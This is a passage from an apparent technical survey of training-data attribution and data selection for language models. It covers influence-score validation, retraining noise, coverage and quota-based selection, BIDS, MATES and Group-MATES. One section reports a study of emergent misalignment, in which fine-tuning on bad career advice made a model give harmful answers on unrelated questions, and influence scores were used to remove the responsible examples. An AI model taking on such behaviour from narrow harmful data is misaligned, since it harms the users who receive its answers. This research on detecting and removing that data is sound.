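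LDS values are often well above zero. When Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models reached an LDS of 0.464. This doesn't necessarily contradict the fading of influence found in 2023, which was measured by slightly changing the weight of a single example and following one pair of runs. The LDS test replaces a large part of the training data and averages over seeds, so small errors in individual scores can partly cancel.

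Step 3 assumes that the contributions of training examples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by fitting models directly to retraining results. In its fine-tuning experiment on factual associations, a model with a fixed contribution for each group of training data explained 58% of the variance on new subsets, while a model that allowed interactions explained 67%. A low LDS can therefore reflect redundant or complementary data as well as inaccurate scores.

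### Correcting for retraining noise

Retraining noise also lowers the LDS. Averaging the output over $R$ seeds leaves some noise in step 2. This noise is unrelated to the influence scores, so it doesn't change the covariance between predictions and outputs. But it does increase the variance of the outputs, by the noise variance divided by $R$. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so Vary and colleagues obtain

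$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

$\lambda$ is the variance between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance between subsets that would remain with unlimited seeds. They estimate a $\lambda$ of 3.43 for CIFAR-10. If the true correlation is 0.40, the measured correlation would be $0.40/\sqrt{4.43}$, or about 0.19, with one seed per subset, and $0.40/\sqrt{1.686}$, or about 0.31, with five. The table shows the measured correlations for the same true correlation on all three of their main datasets. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

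| Dataset and model | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The image classifier may have been so much noisier because it started from random parameters, while BERT and GPT-2 started from pretrained ones. With one seed per subset, the CIFAR-10 correlation would settle at 0.19 however many subsets the researchers drew.

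Undoing the effect requires an estimate of $\lambda$, which two seeds per subset are enough to provide. The differences between runs on the same subset measure the noise. Subtracting the noise's share from the variance of the subset averages leaves the variance that comes from the data. With this method, Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of the usual five-seed procedure using two to five times fewer training runs.

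The formula applies to ordinary correlation, whereas LDS correlates ranks. Either is easy to convert to the other if predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed, and the conversion was accurate to within 0.006 across 220 settings. The values of $\lambda$ are medians over the target questions, so some questions are noisier. Using few subsets also biases the rank correlation towards zero. For a true value of 0.40 and normally distributed data, this bias is about 0.03 with ten subsets and 0.004 with a hundred. A separate correction removes it.

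Correcting for noise helps to distinguish an estimation artefact from an inconclusive test. On CIFAR-10, scores with a true correlation of 0.40 would produce a one-seed LDS of only 0.19, which looks like evidence of poor scores. But the corrected value describes the average of many training runs, and anyone who trains a single model gets only one run. With a $\lambda$ of 3.43, noise accounts for 3.43/4.43, or 77%, of the variance in output between single runs on random halves of the data. Removing only a few examples would change the output less, while the noise would probably stay about the same.

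### What random subsets miss

LDS tests scores on random subsets, but people usually select data from one end of the ranking. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, a random half contains about 500 of the 1,000 highest-scoring ones, with a standard deviation of 15. Almost every model in the test will have trained on between 450 and 550 of them, and no model will have trained on all 1,000 or gone without them entirely.

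An estimator could therefore order most of the data well and still put the wrong examples at the top. Errors are especially likely there, because the highest scores tend to include the largest overestimates. Choe and colleagues often found outliers with very large gradients at the top of unscaled rankings.

They also ran a brittleness test, which removes the $k$ highest-scoring examples, retrains with several seeds and measures how much the output changes. In their experiments on small models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other methods, including TRAK where they could run it. LoGra was also almost 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC at scoring data for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting. But the brittleness test only removes the top examples. Training on them alone is a harder case, because they may duplicate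 one another.

### Recovering the text that taught a skill

Sindlinger and colleagues checked the top of the ranking in another way. They removed all the training text they could find with a certain property, trained a second model on the rest, and identified the questions that only the first model answered correctly. They took this as confirmation that the first model had learned those answers from the removed text. Then they tested whether the first model's influence scores picked out that text.

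For grammar, they trained models in the style of GPT-2 on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Besides reflexive pronouns, they studied three patterns:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" against "There are all cars"
- question word order, as in "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?"
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that need a negation or similar context, as in "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore"

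The researchers ranked 5 million training sentences by influence contrast and counted how many of the top ten had the property. The table gives their results for the largest model, in percent. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Pattern | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, text removed | Recovered by gradient similarity | By TrackStar | By K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
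| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word order | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns. Gradient similarity was usually worst, though it beat TrackStar on question word order. For facts, the researchers used their Wikipedia model and counted only sentences that mentioned both halves of the fact. At most 26% of the top ten sentences matched, or 35% for the model trained on openly licensed text. TrackStar was the best method for facts, with K-FAC close behind. These rates are far above chance, because the sentences removed for all the Wikipedia facts together made up 1.2% of the corpus, so those that matched any one fact were much rarer.

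The amount of training text made only a modest difference for three of the patterns. For reflexive pronouns, the recovery rate was considerably higher in the smaller models. That result is hard to interpret, because removing the reflexive sentences from the smallest model's training text raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%. The test works only if the model learned the pattern from those sentences, and there is little sign that this one did.

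#### Comparison with word search

The researchers also compared influence with BM25, a standard search method that scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 recovered reflexive sentences perfectly, compared with 30.3% for K-FAC. It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. The perfect result is unsurprising, since the researchers had identified reflexive sentences by searching for words such as "himself". BM25 did poorly on facts because the contrast between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" left it with only the country names to search for. It improved substantially when it searched for the correct sentence alone.

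The influence scores depended heavily on exact words too. Among the matching sentences that K-FAC retrieved for the largest model, 96.3% of those for reflexive pronouns contained the same pronoun as the test sentence, and 88.5% of those for quantifiers contained the same quantifier. Matches for negative polarity items varied the most, with 17.4% using a different item, such as "ever" for "anymore".

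#### Text without the property

Most of the retrieved grammar sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might support "The boy hurt himself", and a sentence with an ordinary negation might support a negative polarity item. For facts, most of the retrieved sentences named only one half of the fact, and 22% of the top ten were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to rescaling the gradients to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A few other sentences expressed the right relation but gave the wrong answer, such as the capital of Germany when the question was about France.

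A high-scoring sentence without the property isn't necessarily an estimation artefact, because other text might also have helped. The test measures only whether high influence scores go to the text that the researchers expected. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues that tested this for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

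Some of the errors also come from the test itself. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences the filter labelled as having the question pattern had it, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that did. Even a perfect influence method would therefore have scored below 100%. Retraining noise is another problem, because the researchers trained each model only once. When they removed the supporting sentences from Wikipedia, answers changed from right to wrong for 261 facts, but from wrong to right for 158. They suggest that removing sentences about one fact eliminates rival answers to others. For instance, a model that has seen less about Warsaw may be more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital. But noise would also cause changes in both directions, so some of the 261 facts may never have depended on the removed sentences.

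### Removing bad advice and retraining

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) test the extremes more directly in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful data makes it behave harmfully elsewhere. They fine-tuned their main model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another language model judged about 45% of its answers to 44 unrelated questions harmful after fine-tuning, compared with less than 5% before. The scores estimated how much each example contributed to this behaviour, so a high score here indicates a harmful influence on the model.

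The researchers removed 20% of the examples, chosen in different ways, and fine-tuned the model again. They ran each version 12 times, with four starting seeds and three data orders. As a baseline, they used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text without using the model's gradients.

| Examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
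| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Retraining therefore supported both ends of the influence ranking. The scores also contained information that WildGuard's classifications did not, although WildGuard had an unusually hard task because every example was bad advice. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC did less well, but EK-FAC was at least as good for choosing what to remove. An example's harmfulness to a reader evidently differs from its effect on a model. Gradient similarity, which leaves out curvature, did nearly as well as EK-FAC throughout, so including curvature made little difference in this setting.

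To test the middle of the ranking, Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. The model trained on the top tenth gave harmful answers at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the bottom tenth at a rate about 20 points lower. Between these groups, the rate generally rose with the score, though not at every step. Part of the difference may come from how strongly the examples teach any behavior, because models trained on the lowest-scoring fifth also gave bad advice on the original topic less often, at just under 80% compared with about 95%.

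A single fixed score can't describe how the lowest-scoring examples affected the model, because their effect depended on the other training data. Removing them made the model more harmful, so they seemed to reduce harmful behaviour when mixed with worse examples. But when the researchers trained on only the lowest-scoring 5%, about 20% of the model's answers were harmful, far more than before fine-tuning.

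The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores from other models, most of those scores were worse than OLMo's own at separating the more harmful examples from the less harmful ones. A ranking confirmed by retraining one model therefore needs another check before someone uses it to choose data for a different model.

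## Choosing a training set from the scores

Top-k selection keeps the $k$ highest-scoring examples. It can choose a poor training set even when every score is accurate, because an example's worth depends on what else is in the set, as with the two contributors who held the same data.

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, therefore treat an example's worth as a function of the examples already chosen. If $R(S)$ is the error of a model trained on set $S$, adding example $i$ reduces the error by

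$$g_i(S) = R(S) - R(S\cup\{i\})$$

Someone who has picked five examples and wants a sixth needs to know how much each candidate would add to those five. Leave-one-out gives only the value a candidate adds to the rest of the pool, and Data Shapley gives only an average of the value it adds to many different sets.

### Interchangeable examples

Bai and Zhi work out the consequences for a pool with $r$ modes of $m$ examples each. A mode is a group of interchangeable examples, such as questions that all test the same rule. The model learns all that a mode can teach from one example, and every mode missing from the training set adds the same error, $\rho$. The first example chosen from a mode is therefore worth $\rho$, and any later one is worth nothing.

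If each mode in this pool has at least two examples, every example has a leave-one-out value of zero, because removing it leaves another from the same mode. Data Shapley gives every example $\rho/m$. When examples are added in random order, an example reduces the error only if it comes before the other $m-1$ in its mode, which happens with probability $1/m$. Both values are correct, but neither can be used to rank the examples, because all of them tie under each method.

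The same happens with any symmetric score, meaning one that treats interchangeable examples alike. With random tie-breaking, top-k selection then amounts to drawing $k$ examples at random. In a large pool, each draw misses a given mode with probability $1-1/r$, so the expected number of modes covered is

$$r\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{r}\right)^{k}\right)$$

With ten modes, ten random picks cover 6.5 on average. Greedy coverage, which recalculates after every pick what each example would add, covers all ten. Random picks fall furthest short of greedy coverage when the number of picks is close to the number of modes. Two random picks cover 1.9 modes on average, and thirty cover 9.6.

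Real scores rarely tie exactly, because noise separates near-copies. Bai and Zhi prove that if the noise is independent across examples, top-k selection still can't cover more equal-sized modes on average than random selection does. When the score favours some modes, top-k selection covers fewer, because it takes every example from one mode before starting on the next. In a simulation with ten modes of five examples each, the top ten examples came from two modes.

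Combining scores from several random seeds makes a selection easier to reproduce, but the selected set may still be just as narrow. *SCARV* (2026) added near-duplicates to the training data of a simple sentiment classifier, then ranked the sentences by loss. Rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.60, which rose to 0.84 when each ranking used the median of an example's scores over five seeds.

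The result also depends on the modes being equal in size. Suppose nine modes have one example each and a tenth has 91. Nine examples picked at random cover 1.8 modes on average, but the nine with the highest leave-one-out values cover nine modes, because only the nine unique examples have a value above zero. Data Shapley also ranks these nine first. Top-k selection can therefore work well when the rare examples are the ones that matter.

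Retraining a language model after every pick would take far too much compute. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) instead estimates the dependence between examples. It adds an interaction term to the sum of the influence scores, using the curvature of the target quantity. A group of near-copies can then count for less than the sum of their individual scores.

### When the highest-valued examples make the best set

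Wang and colleagues prove that Data Shapley values can be no better than guessing for comparing training sets. Their proof relies on the fact that a pool of $n$ examples has $2^n-1$ non-empty subsets, each with its own performance, but only $n$ Data Shapley values. Many different patterns of performance therefore produce the same values. For any two training sets, the proof constructs one pattern in which the first set is better and another in which the second is better, with identical values in both.

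Selection by Data Shapley is always optimal if performance has the form

$$V(S) = f\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S} w_i\Bigr)$$

where $f$ is an increasing function. Each example has a fixed weight $w_i$, and a larger total weight never makes the model worse. Gains may shrink as the set grows, since $f$ can flatten out, but they must depend only on the total. A kernel classifier, which lets training examples vote according to their similarity to the question, fits this form for a single test question. Each example adds a fixed vote for or against the right answer. Over several questions, the same example can have a different vote on each, so the guarantee may no longer hold.

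The equal-mode pool can't have this form. If one mode contains $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the other contains $b_1$ and $b_2$, then $\{a_1,b_1\}$ beats $\{a_1,a_2\}$, so $b_1$ must have a larger weight than $a_2$. But $\{a_2,b_2\}$ also beats $\{b_1,b_2\}$, so $a_2$ must have a larger weight than $b_1$, which is impossible if the weights are fixed.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that data values are better at excluding bad data than at choosing among good data. They trained logistic regression models on several datasets and reversed some of the labels. The examples with the highest Data Shapley values did slightly better or worse than an average random subset when no labels were reversed, but came close to or surpassed the best of 50,000 random subsets when many were. The test favoured Data Shapley because the researchers measured performance on the same validation data they had used to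 compute the values.

### Balancing by label

Bai and Zhi tested several scores on synthetic data with ten classes, each forming one mode. The top ten examples covered 6.0 classes when ranked by Data Shapley, 6.5 by prototypicality (closeness to the class average), and 6.7 by leverage (how much an example's features stand out). Choosing ten examples greedily for coverage reached 9.7 classes. A classifier trained on the greedy selection was 89.5% accurate, compared with 63.7% for the best of the scores. With fifty examples, prototypicality did slightly better than greedy selection, at 95.1% to 94.2%.

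On real photographs, the simplest fix was to take the same number of examples from each class and use the score only to rank examples within a class. The table gives the percent accuracy of a classifier trained on ten CIFAR-10 images, using features from a pretrained image model.

| Ranking | Top ten overall | Top one from each class |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.4 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 41.9 | 57.9 |
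| Data Shapley | 56.3 | 78.1 |
| Prototypicality | 35.3 | 85.1 |

Greedy coverage, which used no labels, scored 75.9%. Choosing by prototypicality worked worst across classes but best within them. But balancing the classes can't make an uninformative score useful. Even with balancing, leave-one-out did worse than a random choice from each class. In a separate test with TracIn, balancing raised accuracy only from about 22% to 29%, while an unbalanced random choice reached 49%.

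Bai and Zhi recommend balancing the selection across labels when the available labels correspond to the modes, and covering the model's feature space when they don't. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes grouped into 20 broader categories. When the selector knew only the broader categories, greedy coverage within each category gave 41.9% accuracy on the 100 classes, compared with 24.0% for balancing the categories and ranking by prototypicality.

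Coverage methods can also fail, because they find only the groups that the features separate. Waterbirds contains photographs of land birds and water birds, some against the wrong background, and the features grouped the photographs mainly by background. With twenty images, the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background was 21–23% for the coverage methods and 36% for random selection.

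Coverage also favours outliers, which may be errors. Bai and Zhi corrupted 30% of a CIFAR-100 pool with outlying features and random labels. Of the examples chosen by greedy coverage, 97% were corrupted, and accuracy fell to 1%, no better than guessing. When they excluded the less typical half of the pool before applying coverage, the selection contained no corrupted examples and accuracy was 38.7%.

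A text experiment gave similar results. With twenty messages from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, leverage reached 15.6%, random selection 27.5%, greedy coverage 35.8% and class-balanced prototypicality 42.6%. But the experiment used a simple classifier on fixed features, so it is weak evidence about fine-tuning a language model.

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned language models to compare coverage with example scores, but the scores measured difficulty rather than influence. For coverage, they grouped the training data into clusters and took one example from each. On three multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection, which already spreads evenly over a single kind of question.

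Coverage helped more on Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of instructions, but not consistently. With 5% of the data, it beat random selection on the knowledge benchmark MMLU, 62.6% to 61.2%, tied on a reasoning benchmark, and lost on a programming benchmark, 31.8% to 36.5%. With 25%, it beat random selection on programming, 40.2% to 37.5%.

### Word problems and general instructions

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, applied top-k selection to a pool with two obvious groups: 5,000 training problems from GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and 5,000 general instruction-response pairs from Dolly. The target set was 100 other GSM8K problems. The researchers used the LESS method to compute influence scores for the pool, selected the top 1,000 examples and fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on them for five epochs. They repeated this with three random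 pools.

In every pool, top-k selection took 1,000 GSM8K problems and no Dolly examples. Most of these problems were also similar in length, with prompts of about 30 to 66 words. To use quotas instead, the researchers divided each source into four equal groups by prompt length and took the 125 highest-scoring examples from each group, for a total of 500 per source.

The table shows average percent accuracy on the GSM8K test and on ASDiv, another collection of word problems. The length-matched set was selected at random with the same range of prompt lengths as the top-k set. For the last row, the researchers recomputed only 30% of the training gradients at the final checkpoint and estimated the other scores from older ones.

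| Training set | GSM8K | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 26.3 | 16.3 |
| Random | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Random, length-matched | 32.3 | 17.0 |
| Source and length quotas | 55.3 | 33.9 |
| Same quotas, 30% of gradients recomputed | 51.0 | 31.9 |

The quotas beat random selection in all three pools, by 13 to 19 points on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned again on the same selections with new seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4 points, so retraining noise is unlikely to explain the lead. Top-k selection's results were less consistent. It trailed random selection by 33 points in the first pool and 4.5 in the second, and matched it in the third.

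Source balance alone doesn't explain why the quotas did better than random selection. The random sets were already about half GSM8K, with 525 and 490 problems in the two pools for which Su and colleagues give counts. They would also have spread fairly evenly over the length groups, which were equal in size. The main difference was that the quotas took the highest-scoring examples from each group. The scores therefore seem useful for choosing examples within a group, even though they led to a poor choice between groups.

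The length-matched comparison is harder to interpret because matching the prompt lengths of the top-k set also changed the mixture. GSM8K problems were more common at those lengths and made up 77% and 84% of the selection in the same two pools. The length-matched set's low accuracy could come from the narrow range of lengths, the extra GSM8K problems or both.

Su and colleagues varied the quotas in the first pool, with one training run for each version and a test of 200 GSM8K problems.

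| Selection rule | GSM8K share of training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source and length quotas | 50% | 65.5 |
| Source and length quotas | 70% | 40.0 |
| Source and length quotas | 80% | 35.0 |
| Length quotas only | 100% | 10.0 |
| Source quotas only | 50% | 41.0 |
| Top-k | 100% | 22.0 |

Sampling error alone is about 3.5 points, so the difference between 70% and 80% could be noise. The 25-point drop between 50% and 70% is much larger. The equal split did well only when the researchers also balanced prompt lengths.

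To set quotas without source labels, the researchers also clustered the examples by their gradients, which separated GSM8K from Dolly with 99.8% purity. Quotas proportional to cluster size produced a nearly equal split and scored 57.9% on the full GSM8K test. Random selection from that pool scored 52.9%, and retraining noise could explain the difference. Taking the same number of examples from every cluster reduced accuracy to 35.0%, so how the quotas are set can matter as much as whether they are used.

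### Closeness to the target

Top-k selection had the lowest training loss of all the selections and the lowest accuracy on both tests. GSM8K's own training problems resemble the GSM8K test about as closely as training data can without copying the test questions, so if closeness to the target were enough, top-k selection should at least have produced a distribution-match gain. A high influence score can therefore reflect closeness to the target without leading to any benchmark gain.

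The published comparison doesn't show that the scores are estimation artefacts. It measures accuracy, whereas the scores predict a change in loss on GSM8K solutions. The top-k set may have lowered that loss without producing more correct answers, or its examples may have been too redundant to lower it as much as their summed scores implied. Measuring the fine-tuned models' loss on the target problems would distinguish between these explanations.

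The answer format may also have affected the results. Su and colleagues trained on conversations between a user and an assistant, but tested the models with eight worked examples in the prompt. They limited each answer to 256 tokens and required an exact match after removing punctuation and extra spaces. A correct solution could count as wrong if it ran past the limit or gave the answer in an unexpected form.

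Su and colleagues note that every selection method was evaluated on the same test and that all the accuracies were below published few-shot results for the original model. The comparison may therefore partly show which training set least harmed the model's ability to answer in the required format. Using the same test doesn't remove this problem, because the selections contained different proportions of GSM8K conversations and could have changed the model's answer style by different amounts.

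The ASDiv results don't settle the question either. Selection with quotas beat random selection by 16.4 points on GSM8K and 9.0 on ASDiv, so more than half of the lead carried over to different word problems. But the researchers used the same prompts and exact-match scoring for both, so a difference in answer format could have contributed to both leads. Grading only the final number, and testing the original model the same way, would show how much of the difference came from mathematical ability.

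The advantage of the quotas didn't extend to a different model. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the sets they had selected with Qwen in the first pool. Mistral scored 39.7% on GSM8K after training on the quota set and 42.7% after training on the random set. The difference is small enough to be retraining noise, but there is no sign of the 13-point lead the quota set had on Qwen.

### Normalising the scores

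Quotas require someone to decide how much of each kind of data to include. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, propose BIDS, which adjusts the scores instead. BIDS is meant for selecting data for several tasks at once. Influence scores can be much larger on one task than on another, and an ordinary ranking then favours that task even if the model has little to gain there.

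BIDS starts with a table of scores $A_{ij}$, which give the influence of training example $i$ on target question $j$. It standardises each question's scores by subtracting their mean $\mu_j$ and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Suppose one training example scores 0.010 on a history question, where the mean score is 0.009 and the standard deviation is 0.001. Another scores 0.003 on a logic question, where the mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.0005. The first has the higher raw score, but its standardised score is 1 and the second's is 4, so BIDS would choose the second.

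BIDS then chooses examples one at a time. For every remaining example, it finds the question on which the example's standardised score most exceeds the average of those already selected:

$$\Delta_i = \max_j\Bigl(\tilde{A}_{ij}-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k\in T}\tilde{A}_{kj}\Bigr)$$

The method adds the example with the largest $\Delta_i$ to $T$, the set selected so far. If $T$ contains a single example, an exact copy of that example has a $\Delta_i$ of zero. This discourages repetition, although the method never recalculates the influence scores themselves.

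Standardising by target question wouldn't by itself have put Dolly examples into Su and colleagues' selection. For any one question, it subtracts the same mean from every training example's score and divides by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Su and colleagues therefore tested a variant that standardises scores within each training source, so that Dolly examples are scored relative to each other, and then selects the highest scores overall. On the 200-problem test, this variant reached 53.5%, or 61.5% when they standardised within groups defined by both source and length. The corresponding quotas reached 65.5%, but the difference from the better variant is within the noise.

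Dai and colleagues tested BIDS by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on subsets of UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, programming and logic problems. The target set contained equal numbers of questions from seven benchmarks. They compared BIDS with a version of LESS that ranks each example by its average influence on the benchmark it helps most. The table gives the average score, in percent, across the seven benchmarks.

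| Share of data selected | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

Among the examples LESS selected, the highest influence score was most often for MMLU, yet MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of random selection at every size. Dai and colleagues conclude that favouring a task with high influence scores can harm performance even on that task. Differences this small are weak evidence of harm, but they suggest that LESS chose many examples for a benchmark whose accuracy they hardly changed.

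BIDS had the highest average at every size, but much of its lead over random selection came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. At the 15% size, BIDS scored 22.6% on IFEval and random selection scored 18.8%, while random selection averaged slightly higher on the other six benchmarks, 50.3% to 50.0%.

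## Measuring accuracy gains against random selection

The natural baseline for selected data is an equal amount of data drawn at random from the same pool. Almost any reasonable text improves a weak model, so a gain over the model's starting accuracy may show only that the pool is useful. The gain over random selection shows what the influence scores added, provided it is larger than the variation between random draws and between training seeds.

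The evidence comes from two stages of training. Pretraining builds a language model from scratch, using billions of words of ordinary text. Instruction tuning then adapts that model using thousands of example requests and answers.

### Pretraining on texts scored one at a time

Computing a gradient for every document in a web corpus is very expensive. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, instead measured the effect of a small sample of texts directly and trained a second model to predict the effect of the rest. Their method alternates between scoring and training:

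1. Pause the training run and measure the model's loss on a target set. Yu and colleagues used LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word from a long passage.
2. Train the model for one step on a single text, and measure the target loss again.
3. Repeat step 2 for many texts, starting each time from the same paused model.
4. Train BERT-base, a small pretrained language model, to predict these measurements from the texts alone.
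5. Use its predictions to choose 20% of the pool, and continue the main training run on that selection for 10,000 steps.

The measurement in step 2 is

$$m(x) = L_{\text{target}}(\theta) - L_{\text{target}}(\theta_x)$$

where $\theta_x$ are the parameters after one step on text $x$. A positive value means that the text helped. With plain gradient descent and a small step, $m(x)$ is close to the product of gradients that TracIn adds up over training. MATES measures this one-step effect instead of estimating it, but like TracIn it leaves out how the step would change the effect of later ones.

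The first 10,000 steps use random data, because measurements from a new model aren't yet useful. After that, MATES repeats the cycle every 10,000 steps. A full run needs about 160,000 measurements, which take 14 hours on eight GPUs for a 1-billion-parameter model. Step 5 also adds some randomness to the predictions, so that high-scoring texts are more likely to be selected but don't make up the entire selection.

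Repeating the cycle matters because a text's effect changes as the model learns. In one run, a Wikipedia passage about American football fell from near the top of 80,000 texts after 20,000 steps to 22,998th after 30,000. A page about forklift training rose from 5,954th after 10,000 steps to near the top after 40,000. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only once, the correlation between its predictions and later measurements was always below 0.5. With regular updates, the correlation reached about 0.7. *OPUS* (2026) goes further and scores a new batch of candidate texts at every training step.

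#### Gains and their uncertainty

Yu and colleagues trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each from C4, a filtered web corpus. They tested the models on nine question-answering and reasoning tasks. The target set did not come from any of these tasks. For the smaller model, average accuracy was 45.8% with MATES versus 44.5% with randomly selected data. For the larger model, it was 47.5% versus 46.4%.

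Both gains are roughly twice their standard error if the errors on the nine tasks are independent. Under that assumption, the standard error is about 0.45 points for each average and about 0.6 points for the difference between two models. The published standard errors for these averages are 1.3 to 1.4 points, large enough to make both gains look like noise. But they are close to the mean of the nine tasks' own standard errors, and an average over nine tasks is more precise than a typical single task. MATES also beat random selection on eight of the nine tasks with the smaller model and on all nine with the larger one.

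The choice of test questions is therefore unlikely to explain the gains. However, these standard errors don't include retraining noise, which would take several training runs per method to estimate.

Much of the improvement did not require influence scores. SemDeDup, which removes texts that are near-duplicates in meaning, raised average accuracy by 0.7 points over random selection at both sizes. It trailed MATES by 0.6 and 0.4 points, which is no more than the error from the test questions alone. DSIR, which favours web text that shares words and phrases with Wikipedia, did slightly worse than random selection.

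Selection uses compute that could have gone to more training. Including scoring, MATES used 28% more compute than random selection for the smaller model and 13% more for the larger one. Even so, MATES brought the larger model to random selection's final accuracy with 43% of the total compute.

LESS looks much worse by this standard. It gained 0.1 points for the smaller model. It used 39 times as much compute as random selection because it needs gradients for the whole pool. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution methods, reports each method's estimated compute in its selection tests for pretraining and fine-tuning.

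### Pretraining on texts scored together

MATES assumes that each text's effect is independent of the others. In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption soon fails. A selection based on individual effects diverged from one based on joint effects after about a hundred texts, fewer than in a single training batch.

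Their method, Group-MATES, trains the model on one text and then another, and measures the combined change in target loss. A small model learns to predict this change from the two texts. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their predicted individual effects and $c$ is the similarity of their embeddings, from −1 to 1, the prediction starts out as

$$s_1 + (1-c)\,s_2$$

and training adjusts how strongly similarity counts. For example, let the individual effects be 0.5 and 0.4. If the two texts have a similarity of 1, the second adds nothing and the total is 0.5. If the similarity is 0, the effects add up to 0.9. If it is −0.5, the second text counts for more than its individual effect and the total is 1.1.

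In one example from Yu and colleagues, a text that defines the greatest common divisor and a worked problem that uses it help more together than separately. The learned model predicted overlaps between texts well but had trouble with the strongest cases of mutual help.

Group-MATES selects texts one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. Comparing every pair in a web corpus would take too much computation, so it sorts the pool into 10,000 clusters and compares pairs only within each cluster.

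Yu and colleagues tested the method on DataComp-LM (DCLM), a data-selection competition whose pool is already filtered and deduplicated. They used 128 examples from FLAN, a collection of instructions for many tasks, as the target set. The score is centred accuracy across 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect performance.

| Selection | 412M parameters, 32.8B tokens | 1.4B parameters, 28.0B tokens |
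|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| Educational quality | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| MATES | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

The paper describes the larger of the two gains as a 10% improvement, which is about two points relative to a score of about 21. The published version, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, reports relative gains of 3.5% to 9.4% over random selection at three scales, up to 3 billion parameters.

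When Yu and colleagues ignored similarity between texts, the smaller model's score fell from 23.5 to 22.7, so accounting for similarity produced roughly a third of the gain. This is further evidence that redundancy limits what individual scores can achieve. Choosing texts by their measured joint effect nearly doubled the gain in a short experiment over the last 100 steps of training, but measuring every candidate that way would be too slow for a full run.

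The gains were also uneven across tasks. For the smaller model, about half of the improvement came from the five symbolic problem-solving tasks, where the score rose from 15.6 to 20.5. On five tests of world knowledge, Group-MATES scored slightly below random selection with the smaller model and almost exactly the same with the larger one. The educational-quality filter, by contrast, did best on world knowledge and worse than random selection on reading comprehension at both model sizes.

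### Pretraining without outside models

MATES and Group-MATES both use a pretrained model to predict the scores, so some of the benefit may come from what that model had already learned from other text. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training every model from scratch.

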